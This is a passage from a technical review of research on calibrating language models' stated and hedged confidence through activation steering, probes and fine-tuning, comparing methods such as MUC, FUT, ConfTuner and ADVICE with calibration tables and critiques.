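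Mazzaccara and colleagues found a cleaner effect in logic puzzles, where reducing random features in Qwen3 4B did nothing. They also strengthened the 20 uncertainty features on 34 puzzles that the model had wrongly answered with certainty. The model correctly hedged on 23 of the 34 at 1.5 times the features' normal strength, and on 32 at 2.5 times or more. But they chose these puzzles because they knew the answers were wrong, whereas MUC has to rely on an imperfect detector. Their prompt also supplied the start of the answer, so the model only had to choose between words such as "is" and "might". Disturbing the model can change a factual answer in many other ways.

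The same features had almost no effect on confidence stated as a number. Tripling the features' strength lowered only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings below the top score of 5. The model gave the top score an average probability of 0.95 in these cases, so the features could do little to change the rating. Correcting a model's hedges may therefore leave its numerical confidence unchanged.

### Replacing the samples with probes

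Ji and colleagues also tested a version of MUC that takes less compute because it uses linear probes to predict both semantic entropy and verbal uncertainty instead of sampling answers.

In Llama 8B, using probes lowered the combined detector's AUROC from 0.797 to 0.735 on TriviaQA and from 0.660 to 0.572 on NQ-Open, but only from 0.757 to 0.748 on PopQA. With probes, the combined detector still scored higher on all three datasets than a probe for semantic entropy alone.

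Ji and colleagues describe the steering results with probes as somewhat worse than those with sampling, but comparable. This is fair for NQ-Open, where confident false answers fell from 40.2 to 28.5 percent, which is 84 percent of the reduction achieved with sampling. But they fell only from 23.3 to 22.3 percent on TriviaQA and from 33.7 to 29.7 percent on PopQA, which are respectively 23 and 33 percent of the reduction with sampling. Random vectors gave lower rates on both datasets, 20.1 and 28.8 percent. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the random vectors used strengths calculated from samples. Random vectors with strengths set by the probes would be a better control.

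The cheaper version also added doubt in the wrong places. The table gives the average verbal uncertainty of incorrect and right responses.

| Dataset | No steering | MUC with samples | MUC with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.50 and 0.16 | 0.55 and 0.16 | 0.49 and 0.20 |
| NQ-Open | 0.37 and 0.17 | 0.54 and 0.24 | 0.48 and 0.26 |
| PopQA | 0.61 and 0.17 | 0.73 and 0.20 | 0.59 and 0.39 |

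When semantic uncertainty was estimated from samples, steering increased the difference in verbal uncertainty between wrong and right answers on every dataset. When it was estimated with probes, the difference shrank on TriviaQA and fell from 0.44 to 0.20 on PopQA, where right answers came to sound much more doubtful and wrong answers slightly less so. The correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy still rose from 0.05 to 0.41 on PopQA and reached 0.86 on TriviaQA. The correlation can therefore rise while the wording becomes less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

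On PopQA, probes worked almost as well as samples for detection but much worse for steering, probably because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while MUC uses their size. Suppose two unhedged answers have normalised entropies of 0.1 and 0.8, and a probe predicts 0.5 and 0.6. The order is right, so the AUROC is unaffected, but MUC would steer the first answer five times as strongly as it should and the second too weakly. A probe for MUC therefore needs to predict accurate values, and a high detection score doesn't show that it does.

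## Steering stated confidence to match expected accuracy

MUC changes how an answer is worded, whereas Miao and Ungar change the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. They raise or lower this number to try to match the accuracy that their probe predicts from the model's activations.

### From a probe's estimate to a steering strength

The first stage sets a target for each question. The probe predicts the model's accuracy, and Miao and Ungar correct the prediction using validation questions. If the model is right 45 percent of the time on questions where the probe predicts 60 percent, the target for those questions is 45 percent.

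The second stage converts the target confidence into a steering strength. A strength of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the average activation at that layer. The researchers steered the model at 41 strengths between −2 and 2 on the validation questions and recorded its average stated confidence at each. They then fitted a smooth curve to the results and inverted it to find the strength that produces the target confidence. In a separate experiment, they measured average confidence at seven strengths on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

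| Strength | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 18.2 | 23.1 | 29.3 |
| −0.50 | 29.3 | 51.4 | 35.7 |
| −0.25 | 37.4 | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| 0 | 45.3 | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| 0.25 | 55.1 | 64.7 | 82.1 |
| 0.50 | 71.4 | 88.6 | 84.3 |
| 0.75 | 85.8 | 99.0 | 92.5 |

Suppose the validation questions gave these same averages, and the target for a question is 35 percent. For Llama, this target lies between the averages at strengths −0.50 and −0.25, and linear interpolation gives a strength of about −0.32. A target of 60 percent would need a strength of about +0.33.

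The model then rates its confidence while this steering is applied, in response to a prompt that tells it not to solve the problem. It solves the problem in a separate pass without steering, so the method can't make its answers worse.

The fitted curve corrects a weakness of MUC, which uses the gap between two scores as a steering strength without measuring how much doubt that strength produces. But the curve describes an average over questions, so two questions with a target of 50 percent get the same strength, even if the model would otherwise rate its confidence at 80 on one and 20 on the other. Steering may leave the two ratings far apart.

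### Results on mathematics problems

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on MATH, in percentage points.

| Source of the confidence | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 68.4 | 73.5 | 75.0 |
| Stated confidence, no steering | 14.9 | 35.1 | 36.0 |
| SteerConf | 46.3 | 24.3 | 19.5 |
| Stated confidence, steered | 3.7 | 3.3 | 10.7 |

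Steering reduced the error of stated confidence by a factor of 4.0 in Llama, 10.6 in Mistral and 3.4 in Qwen.

SteerConf is a method that needs only prompts. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, ask a model for an answer and a confidence rating five times, with instructions that range from "very cautious" to "very confident". The final score is

average confidence × share of the most common answer × 1/(1 + *σ*/*μ*),

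where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the five ratings. For example, ratings of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.18, which makes the last factor 0.82. If four of the five answers agree, the score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.82, or 0.52.

The last two factors can't exceed 1, so they can only lower the average rating, which helps when a model is overconfident. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests on seven benchmarks, GPT-3.5's average ECE fell from 41.8 to 20.7 points. But on business ethics questions, Llama 3 70B's ECE rose from 15.0 to 26.5 points, even though its AUROC improved from 0.42 to 0.63. Some of the improvement in AUROC comes just from asking several times. When the models reasoned step by step, five runs of one ordinary prompt gave GPT-3.5 an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.75 for SteerConf. The gap was larger for Llama 3,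 which averaged 0.65 with the ordinary prompt and 0.75 with SteerConf.

The comparison on MATH probably understates what SteerConf can do. SteerConf prompts for an answer and a confidence rating together, whereas the other stated ratings in the table came from a prompt for confidence alone. Miao and Ungar also ran the comparison on base models, which may be worse at following an instruction to be cautious than the chat models SteerConf was designed for.

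The researchers' own method takes a lot of computation because each steered confidence is the average of 50 ratings, although the ratings are short. A user who asked only once would see a single rating, which could be well above or below that average. The researchers also sampled 50 solutions to each test question to measure accuracy. These solutions are necessary only for evaluation, but training the probe requires similar sampling and an answer key.

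A low ECE doesn't show that the steered ratings separate easy problems from hard ones, and the paper gives no AUROC. Its Brier scores allow a rough check. These appear to compare each question's average rating with the share of its 50 solutions that were right, rather than with a single right or wrong answer. On this measure, a model that always stated its average accuracy would get a score equal to the variance in accuracy across questions.

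The token probabilities give an estimate of the variance of accuracy across questions. In Mistral, they exceeded accuracy by 0.735 on average, and the average squared gap was 0.575. If the token probability was about the same for every question, the variance of accuracy was 0.575 − 0.735², or 0.035. The best constant confidence would therefore have an average squared gap of 0.035, while steered confidence had a lower one, 0.021. For Llama, the figures are 0.036 for the constant and 0.024 for steered confidence. For Qwen, they are 0.025 and 0.035, so a constant confidence may have been more accurate than the steered ratings. The assumption that token probability barely varied may be wrong, but these estimates show why an AUROC is needed.

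### Why not show the probe's estimate?

The steered rating is an indirect copy of the probe's estimate. If stage one estimates that the model has a 35 percent chance of being right, stage two steers the model to output "35". An interface could show the 35 percent directly, without the steering curve or the 50 ratings. The results don't include the ECE of the probe's estimate, so it's unclear whether the steered ratings are better calibrated. They could easily be worse, because steering could add noise.

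Other work uses the estimate directly. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) trains a classifier on the activations from a model's answer and reports the classifier's probability that the answer is correct. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applies a similar method to a model that forecasts events. Before the model began its written reasoning, probes predicted which forecasts would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.76. Probes that used attention to combine activations across tokens ranked forecasts well but were overconfident. Probes based on the activations' covariance ranked them equally well and were much better calibrated.

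In this method, the model writes only a confidence number, in a separate pass from its answer. Steering therefore lacks the advantage it would have if it also changed how the model acted on its confidence, such as by making it look up a fact when it was unsure. This makes steering more useful as evidence that a direction controls stated confidence than as a way to inform users.

### Confidence or obedience?

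The steering vector may not represent confidence itself. Miao and Ungar built it from eleven versions of the confidence prompt, ten of which contain a note about how to rate. One note tells the model that it is extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities and should assign confidence below 20 to most problems. Another says it is a capable problem solver and should not underestimate itself. For each question, they took the average activation over prompts that led to ratings above 75 and subtracted the average over prompts that led to ratings below 25. They then averaged these differences over all questions that had ratings of both kinds.

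The vector could therefore encode obedience to an instruction to sound sure or unsure. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) ran into a similar problem when it tried to build vectors to make a model favour a developer's instructions over a user's. Case studies suggested that the vectors instead made the model follow instructions more closely, regardless of who gave them. That evidence is limited because some of the effects resembled those of random vectors.

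Comparing prompts within each question controls for difficulty and topic, because both averages come from the same question. Miao and Ungar argue that it also controls for prompt framing, but it can't. Once the question is fixed, only the note changes, so any difference in the activations at the end of the prompt must come from the note. Sorting the prompts by the model's actual rating helps a little, because a note that doesn't affect the rating won't put its prompt in the set its author intended, but it doesn't remove the problem.

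The paper also describes the vector as the difference between activations in the top and bottom quarters under the confidence prompt, but doesn't explain how this fits with its other description. If those activations came from prompts without notes, the vector would avoid the obedience problem but no longer control for difficulty.

A better vector would come from different ratings given under one fixed prompt. Kumaran and colleagues built such a vector for Gemma 3 27B, and it changed the model's ratings, so steering confidence doesn't require notes. A useful test would check whether the vector from the notes makes a model follow unrelated instructions more closely. Another would use the probe's target to choose a note for each question. If the chosen notes calibrated the ratings as well as steering does, steering would be unnecessary.

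The objection weakens the claim that the vector is the model's own representation of confidence. It doesn't affect the calibration results, because a rating of 35 percent is equally useful whether the model is uncertain or only complying.

### Turning down ten components

Zhao and colleagues intervened on the ten components their search had ranked as most responsible for high confidence in wrong answers. They tried two methods, both at the last token before the rating. Mean ablation replaces each component's output with its average output over prompts that contain the true answer. Steering subtracts from each output a multiple of the average difference between the component's outputs for the model's wrong answer and for the true one.

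The table shows results for the setting with the lowest ECE in each case. That setting was mean ablation for Llama on PopQA and steering in the other five cases. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Model and dataset | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.430 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQ-Open | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.485 | 0.159 |
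| Qwen2.5 3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.263 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.495 | 0.161 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.453 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.265 | 0.242 |

Steering also worked in the larger Qwen2.5 7B, where it reduced ECE from 0.647 to 0.068 on PopQA. Mean ablation was less reliable, reducing the same model's ECE to 0.155 on PopQA but only from 0.626 to 0.615 on NQ-Open.

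Unlike the two-stage method, these interventions apply the same change to every question. They could therefore reduce ECE by making an overconfident model less confident in all its answers, without helping it distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Would a constant confidence do as well?

If a model has accuracy *a* and always states confidence *c*, its Brier score is

*a*(1 − *a*) + (*c* − *a*)².

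A model that always states the same confidence scores best when that confidence equals its accuracy. With an accuracy of 20 percent, always stating 20 percent gives an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.160. Llama's best result on PopQA is almost the same, with an ECE of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.161.

An accuracy of about 20 percent is plausible, since the larger Llama 3.1 8B answered 23.5 percent of PopQA questions correctly in Ji and colleagues' tests. If the smaller model's accuracy were 25 percent, the best constant confidence would score 0.188, and a score of 0.161 would show some ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show whether the model has this ability.

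Their results at other strengths suggest that the lowest ECE came at a cost.

| Intervention on Llama, PopQA | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering, strength 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |

When the strength rose from 0.5 to 0.6, ECE fell by two thirds but the Brier score got worse, so the ratings almost certainly became less able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If accuracy was near 20 percent, the ratings at 0.5 could still distinguish them somewhat. Mean ablation gives each of the ten components the same output for every question, which makes this loss of information unsurprising.

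Qwen's result on PopQA looks slightly better. Its average stated confidence of 66.1 percent and ECE of 0.492 imply an accuracy of about 17 percent. At that accuracy, giving every answer the same confidence would yield a Brier score of 0.141 at best, and steering reached 0.130. On MMLU, the comparison doesn't require an estimate of accuracy, because a confidence of 50 percent on every answer always gives a Brier score of 0.25. Llama's steered ratings were only slightly better than this, at 0.242, and Qwen's were worse, at 0.263.

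So the large reductions in ECE come mostly from lower confidence overall. The ratings probably still contain some information about which answers are right, but these results don't show that steering added any. This fits the earlier finding that these components respond to whether the model has committed to an answer, largely regardless of whether the answer is correct.

Simple corrections to the reported number also did better on ECE. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts each stated confidence into a new one, without changing the model. Zhao and colleagues fitted it on half the questions and tested it on the other half.

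| Model and dataset | ECE with Platt scaling | ECE with best steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQ-Open | 0.016 | 0.103 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.026 | 0.074 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQ-Open | 0.036 | 0.088 |

They present the interventions as evidence that the components cause overconfidence, not as an attempt to beat such methods, and the results support that narrower claim. Platt scaling has the same limit as uniform steering, since it maps confidences through a rising curve that leaves their order unchanged. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) found this pattern with temperature scaling, a related correction that lowered confidence across all questions and achieved a competitive ECE, but whose AUROC remained poor.

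An intervention can be more selective if it first checks which answers are likely to be wrong. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3 4B, which solved mathematics problems and answered "yes" or "no" when asked if it was confident. When a probe flagged an answer as probably wrong but confident, the method rescaled the outputs of some attention heads. One version changed 82.2 percent of the "yes" ratings on wrong answers to "no". Another, which acted on more tokens, reduced ECE from 21.9 to 9.2 points and wrongly changed only 5.1 percent of the "yes" ratings on right answers. Here too, the probe separates right answers from wrong ones, and a user could be shown its warning directly.

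### Directions for ambiguity

A model should also be less confident when a question has more than one meaning. In "Where is the bank?", "bank" could mean a financial institution or the side of a river, and a model that considers only one meaning may be too sure of its answer. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) tested whether directions for ambiguity can improve confidence estimates. Its main tests measured confidence by the probability of the model's answer, rather than by a number the model stated.

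The researchers started with 907 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they were ambiguous. For example, "John and Anna are married" could mean that they are married to each other or to other people, and adding "to each other" makes it clear. The pairs covered four kinds of ambiguity. For each kind, the researchers took the difference between the average activations for ambiguous and clear sentences as a direction. To choose a layer, they asked the model whether each sentence was ambiguous and looked for the layer where steering changed its answer more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones.

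Steering along these directions only occasionally improved results in the seven models tested, which had about 4 to 70 billion parameters. In Llama 3.3 70B, the ambiguity directions beat most random directions in only some settings. The kind of ambiguity whose direction worked best also varied between datasets, which makes it less likely that the gains came from a better grasp of ambiguity.

Steering can lower a model's stated confidence for a bad reason. Asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, a model correctly answered 1935 with a confidence of 5 out of 5. With the ambiguity vector added, it gave the same answer but lowered its confidence to 4 because it had invented a 15th Dalai Lama born in 1965.

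Nikas and colleagues had more success with a training method called DART. It uses LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices while leaving the original weights fixed. The loss for each training question is

(1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × ‖change in activations outside the ambiguity directions‖²,

where λ is the probability the model gives the correct answer. If that probability is 0.1, training mostly teaches the model the answer. If it is 0.9, training mostly discourages changes to the activations other than those along the four ambiguity directions.

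The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions, many of them ambiguous. The calibration error is a version of ECE that uses smoothing instead of bins. AUC-EURO measures how useful the confidences are for deciding when to trust an answer, and F1 measures how closely the answers match the reference answers. Higher is better for both.

| Method | Calibration error | AUC-EURO | F1 |
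|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| LoRA alone | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

DART reduced the calibration error by 0.453, but ordinary LoRA reduced it by 0.416 without any ambiguity directions. Adding the directions reduced the error further, and adding random directions did not, so the ambiguity directions seem to contribute something. But they barely changed AUC-EURO, and the answers were slightly worse than with LoRA alone.

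Gains were generally smaller for stated confidence. In Llama 3.3 70B, steering left AUC-EURO close to the original model's on both MMLU and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. DART improved AUC-EURO only on MMLU.

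## Training models to express their own uncertainty

Steering requires access to a model's activations every time it runs, which chatbot users don't have. MUC also measures the uncertainty of each question by sampling ten answers and grouping them. A developer could instead make these measurements once, during training, and fine-tune the model to express a matching degree of doubt. The trained model would then hedge in a single pass, without steering or repeated sampling.

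### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, build training data from the model's own answers. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), works as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to each question.
2. For each answer, compute the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
3. Choose a phrase that people associate with that share, using a table based on a review of studies of such phrases.
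4. Have another model work the phrase into the answer.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the hedged answers.

Suppose ten answers to the question about England's 29th largest city name Bournemouth six times, Norwich three times and Preston once.

| Answer | Other answers that agree | Training sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Bournemouth | 5 of 9 (0.56) | "It is likely that Bournemouth is England's 29th largest city." |
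| Norwich | 2 of 9 (0.22) | "It is unlikely that Norwich is England's 29th largest city." |
| Preston | 0 of 9 (0) | "It is impossible that Preston is England's 29th largest city." |

The method never checks which city is right, so it needs no answer key. If all ten sentences went into the training set, the cities would keep their original proportions, and the model would learn to add phrases without changing its answers. But the researchers balanced the training set across levels of confidence, which could change those proportions.

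They trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 on 5,654 PopQA questions. The table shows results for the larger OLMo 2 model. Faithfulness is Yona and colleagues' dataset-wide score, which is about 0.5 for a model that never hedges.

| | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Faithfulness, prompt that asks for hedges | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
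| Faithfulness after FUT | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy, ordinary prompt | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy, prompt that asks for hedges | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy after FUT | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |

The gain carried over almost fully to the two datasets not used in training, though these also contain short factual questions, like the training dataset. On PopQA, the smaller OLMo 2 model reached 0.79 and Tülu 3 reached 0.71. Accuracy was 0.4 to 3.3 points lower than with the ordinary prompt, and 3.0 to 6.6 points lower than with the prompt that asks for hedges.

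To check whether training changed the spread of the model's answers, Eikema and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question before and after training and grouped them by meaning. They computed the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the groups' shares. If the shares of three cities changed from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the distance would be 0.1. The distances between the original and trained models were close to those between two batches of answers from the original model, so training barely changed its answers.

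In the printed examples, the hedge comes before the answer, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director of Anything Else", so the model has to choose how much to hedge before it writes the name. A version that added the hedge after the answer as a separate sentence, such as "It is likely.", scored lower in all three models, even though the model could then assess what it had written. In Tülu 3 this version scored only 0.59, no better than prompting.

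The choice of phrases is a weakness because they can mislead readers. On PopQA, the trained 13-billion-parameter model attached "impossible" or "almost impossible" to 54 percent of its answers. Someone who asks for a film's director and reads "It is impossible that Bryan Elsley was the director" will conclude that Elsley did not direct it. The phrase means only that few of the model's other samples named Elsley. "This is a guess" would convey the doubt without denying the answer.

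The faithfulness score doesn't penalise this, because the judge, GPT-5, uses the same scale of phrases as the training data. When the researchers trained with a different set of phrases, they changed the judge's examples to match, and faithfulness was 0.80. Some of the improvement therefore comes from learning the judge's scale. The study did not test how ordinary readers interpret the answers.

### Training stated confidence to match correctness

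Other methods train the number a model states, and use an answer key to tell it which answers were right. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tune a model to minimise

loss = Σ *q<sub>i</sub>* (*y* − *i*/100)²,

where *q<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gives to a rating of *i* percent, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the Brier score averaged over the ratings the model might give. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected loss is lowest when the model states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70 percent, a rating of 70 has an expected loss of 0.21 and a rating of 90 has one of 0.25.

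ConfTuner needs only about 2,000 training questions. These came from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts. On four other datasets, average ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.31 to 0.25 in Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.38 to 0.21 in Ministral 8B. Average AUROC rose from 0.52–0.60 to 0.65–0.68 across the three models.

Training on numerical confidence also improved hedged wording. When Li and colleagues asked the trained Llama model to express uncertainty in words and had GPT-4o rate the hedges, the average AUROC on the same four datasets was 0.67, compared with 0.60 before training. Training therefore seems to affect something that stated confidence and hedging share, even though strengthening Mazzaccara and colleagues' hedging features in Qwen3 hardly changed its numerical ratings.

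Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out ratings and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. For a stated confidence *p*,

reward = ln *p* if the answer is right, and ln(1 − *p*) if it is wrong.

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes extreme overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score. Raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 0.90 to 0.99 doubles the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6, while the squared error rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. The model writes its answer and then rates its confidence, and training applies the reward only to the tokens of the rating. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA, the training dataset, stayed at 63.1 percent.

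On medical exam questions, which were not in the training data, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, ECE barely changed (0.282 before, 0.293 after), but AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. A separate probe trained on TriviaQA did worse on both, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.54. Both tests are multiple-choice, unlike TriviaQA, which may explain the probe's poor transfer. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe trained only on TriviaQA stayed calibrated on three other sets of factual questions, but on mathematics problems it lost its calibration, though it still ranked answers usefully.

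Reinforcement learning has particular difficulty with overconfident models because it relies on confidence ratings that the model samples. If a model almost always states 9 or 10 out of 10, it rarely samples a 4, so training provides little information about the reward for that rating. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes supervised training before reinforcement learning to change the model's initial ratings. ConfTuner avoids the problem because its loss covers every possible rating at once.

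Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, start from a different diagnosis. They gave models different answers to the same question and found that the ratings hardly changed. ADVICE therefore trains on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to TriviaQA questions that the model can answer. Its loss is

*L* = *L*<sub>LM</sub> + max(0, 0.6 − *D*) + max(0, 1 − (*μ*<sub>r</sub> − *μ*<sub>w</sub>)) + |1 − (*μ*<sub>r</sub> + *μ*<sub>w</sub>)|.

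*L*<sub>LM</sub> preserves the model's ability to produce the right answer. *D* measures how much the probabilities of the ratings differ between the two answers, from 0 to about 0.69. *μ*<sub>r</sub> and *μ*<sub>w</sub> are the average confidence in the right and wrong answers. If these averages are 0.9 and 0.8, the last two terms are 0.9 and 0.7. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.1, the terms fall to 0.2 and 0.

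Unlike the other two methods, ADVICE doesn't use a proper scoring rule. If a model can't distinguish the two answers at all, *μ*<sub>r</sub> and *μ*<sub>w</sub> must be equal, and the loss is lowest when both are 0.5. That value matches the training pairs, where half the answers are right by construction, but it would be wrong on a dataset where the model is right 30 percent of the time.

Seo and colleagues compared ADVICE with ConfTuner on MMLU and on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. Neither dataset was in the training data. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

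| Model and dataset | Before training | ADVICE | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.269, 0.508 | 0.086, 0.692 | 0.139, 0.582 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LogiQA | 0.538, 0.505 | 0.230, 0.579 | 0.286, 0.544 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.353, 0.515 | 0.287, 0.627 | 0.360, 0.708 |
| Mistral 7B, LogiQA | 0.518, 0.521 | 0.356, 0.593 | 0.248, 0.631 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 0.210, 0.501 | 0.056, 0.659 | 0.110, 0.757 |
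| Gemma 2 9B, LogiQA | 0.391, 0.509 | 0.119, 0.578 | 0.184, 0.714 |

ADVICE had the lower ECE in five of the six cases, but ConfTuner had the higher AUROC in four, meaning its ratings better separated right answers from wrong ones. ConfTuner had the higher AUROC in every Mistral and Gemma case, where both methods used the same training questions. The two cases where ADVICE had the higher AUROC were both on Llama, for which the researchers used a published ConfTuner model trained on other data. On LogiQA, ADVICE more than halved Llama's ECE but raised its AUROC only to 0.58, so most of the drop in ECE probably came from lower ratings overall.

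### When the two targets disagree

FUT trains a model's stated confidence to match the model's own uncertainty, while ConfTuner, Rewarding Doubt and ADVICE train it to match whether the answer is correct. These targets conflict when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, as Llama does when it says that a third divided by a half is 6. FUT would train the model to say "It is certain that the answer is 6", while ConfTuner's loss would be lowest at a confidence of 0 percent.

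FUT and ConfTuner also conflict when the model rarely gives the right answer. If Norwich were the correct city in the earlier example, FUT would still teach the model to call it unlikely, while ConfTuner would push the model's confidence in it towards 100 percent.

However, a training label of 0 percent doesn't guarantee that the model learns to state low confidence in the falsehood. Suppose a model gives the same answer ten times out of ten to some questions, and 80 percent of those answers are right. If the model can't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones, it gets its best average score under a proper scoring rule by stating 80 percent for all of them, including the false ones. To do better, it needs another sign of error in its activations, or it must learn that it often fails on a recognisable kind of question, such as dividing fractions.

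Eikema and colleagues argue that earlier training should make the model accurate, and that FUT should only teach it to express the uncertainty that remains. They accept that a model trained this way can still be confidently wrong. For a reader who can't check the answer, confidence that matches the model's accuracy is more useful than confidence that matches its internal uncertainty, provided the match with accuracy holds on questions unlike the training data.

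### What the model learns

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on confidence ratings based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. AUROC on new TriviaQA questions rose from 0.55 to 0.77. When Cacioli shuffled the same ratings among the training questions, AUROC was 0.50, so the model had learned more than to give lower numbers.

An earlier preregistered version had failed. Cacioli kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the target ratings were high. AUROC fell to 0.51 because the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. The successful version was still crude, as the model nearly always stated either 5 or 95 percent confidence. Those answers were right 22 and 77 percent of the time, respectively. The model's accuracy also fell by 7.5 points. It fell about as much in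 the failed version, so training on wrong answers is probably not the cause.

A model might also learn which questions are hard without considering its own answer. ADVICE largely rules this out because it pairs right and wrong answers to the same question. When Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with padding tokens, the models still gave high confidence ratings before training, but much lower ones afterwards. Not every model starts with this fault. Gemma 3 27B gave its lowest confidence ratings when Kumaran and colleagues hid the answer.

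ConfTuner has no such safeguard. The trained Llama model was better at rating GPT-4o's answers than GPT-4o was, with an average AUROC of 0.63 compared with 0.59. Llama has no access to GPT-4o's activations, so it must have relied on the difficulty of the question or on its own knowledge of the subject.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, compared activations before and after confidence training. Their reward was another proper scoring rule, 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one, where *p* is the stated confidence. Training with this reward reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049. At the token where the model states its confidence, the similarity between the two sets of activations was close to its maximum of 1 in every layer. The model's token probabilities changed mainly at the confidence digit.

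Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened an existing signal, which fits the findings of Miao and Ungar. However, the similarity measure mostly reflects the directions along which activations vary most, so it could miss a change along a single direction such as the VUF. The measure also doesn't show whether the signal tracks correctness or only agreement among the model's answers.

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) fine-tuned ten models, each with an added probe, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They then compared the predictions with each model's accuracy, measured as the probability the model assigned to the right option, and with its consistency, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on one option, right or wrong.

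| Qwen3.5 9B, trained and tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The training and test questions always covered different topics, but the arithmetic topics were much more alike than the medical ones. When models trained on arithmetic moved to science or medicine, their predictions also followed the consistency of their answers more closely than the accuracy. The models had therefore learned how often they were right on familiar kinds of question, but on other kinds they relied on an internal signal of how settled their answer was.

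The two training targets therefore have similar effects on unfamiliar questions. Yax and colleagues trained the models to predict accuracy, but the models still gave high confidence to many medical questions on which they consistently chose the same wrong option. After either kind of training, a model would thus sound confident when it consistently gives the same false answer to a question far from the training data. This result may not apply fully to ADVICE, ConfTuner and Rewarding Doubt, which rate a finished answer, because activations after an answer can contain information that was missing before it.

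Yax and colleagues found that the signal models learn early in training and carry over to new subjects is agreement among their own answers. This may explain why FUT transferred so well between datasets. Eikema and colleagues did not compare activations before and after FUT, so whether their models learned to use that signal is untested.

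## How far the corrections carry and whether they last

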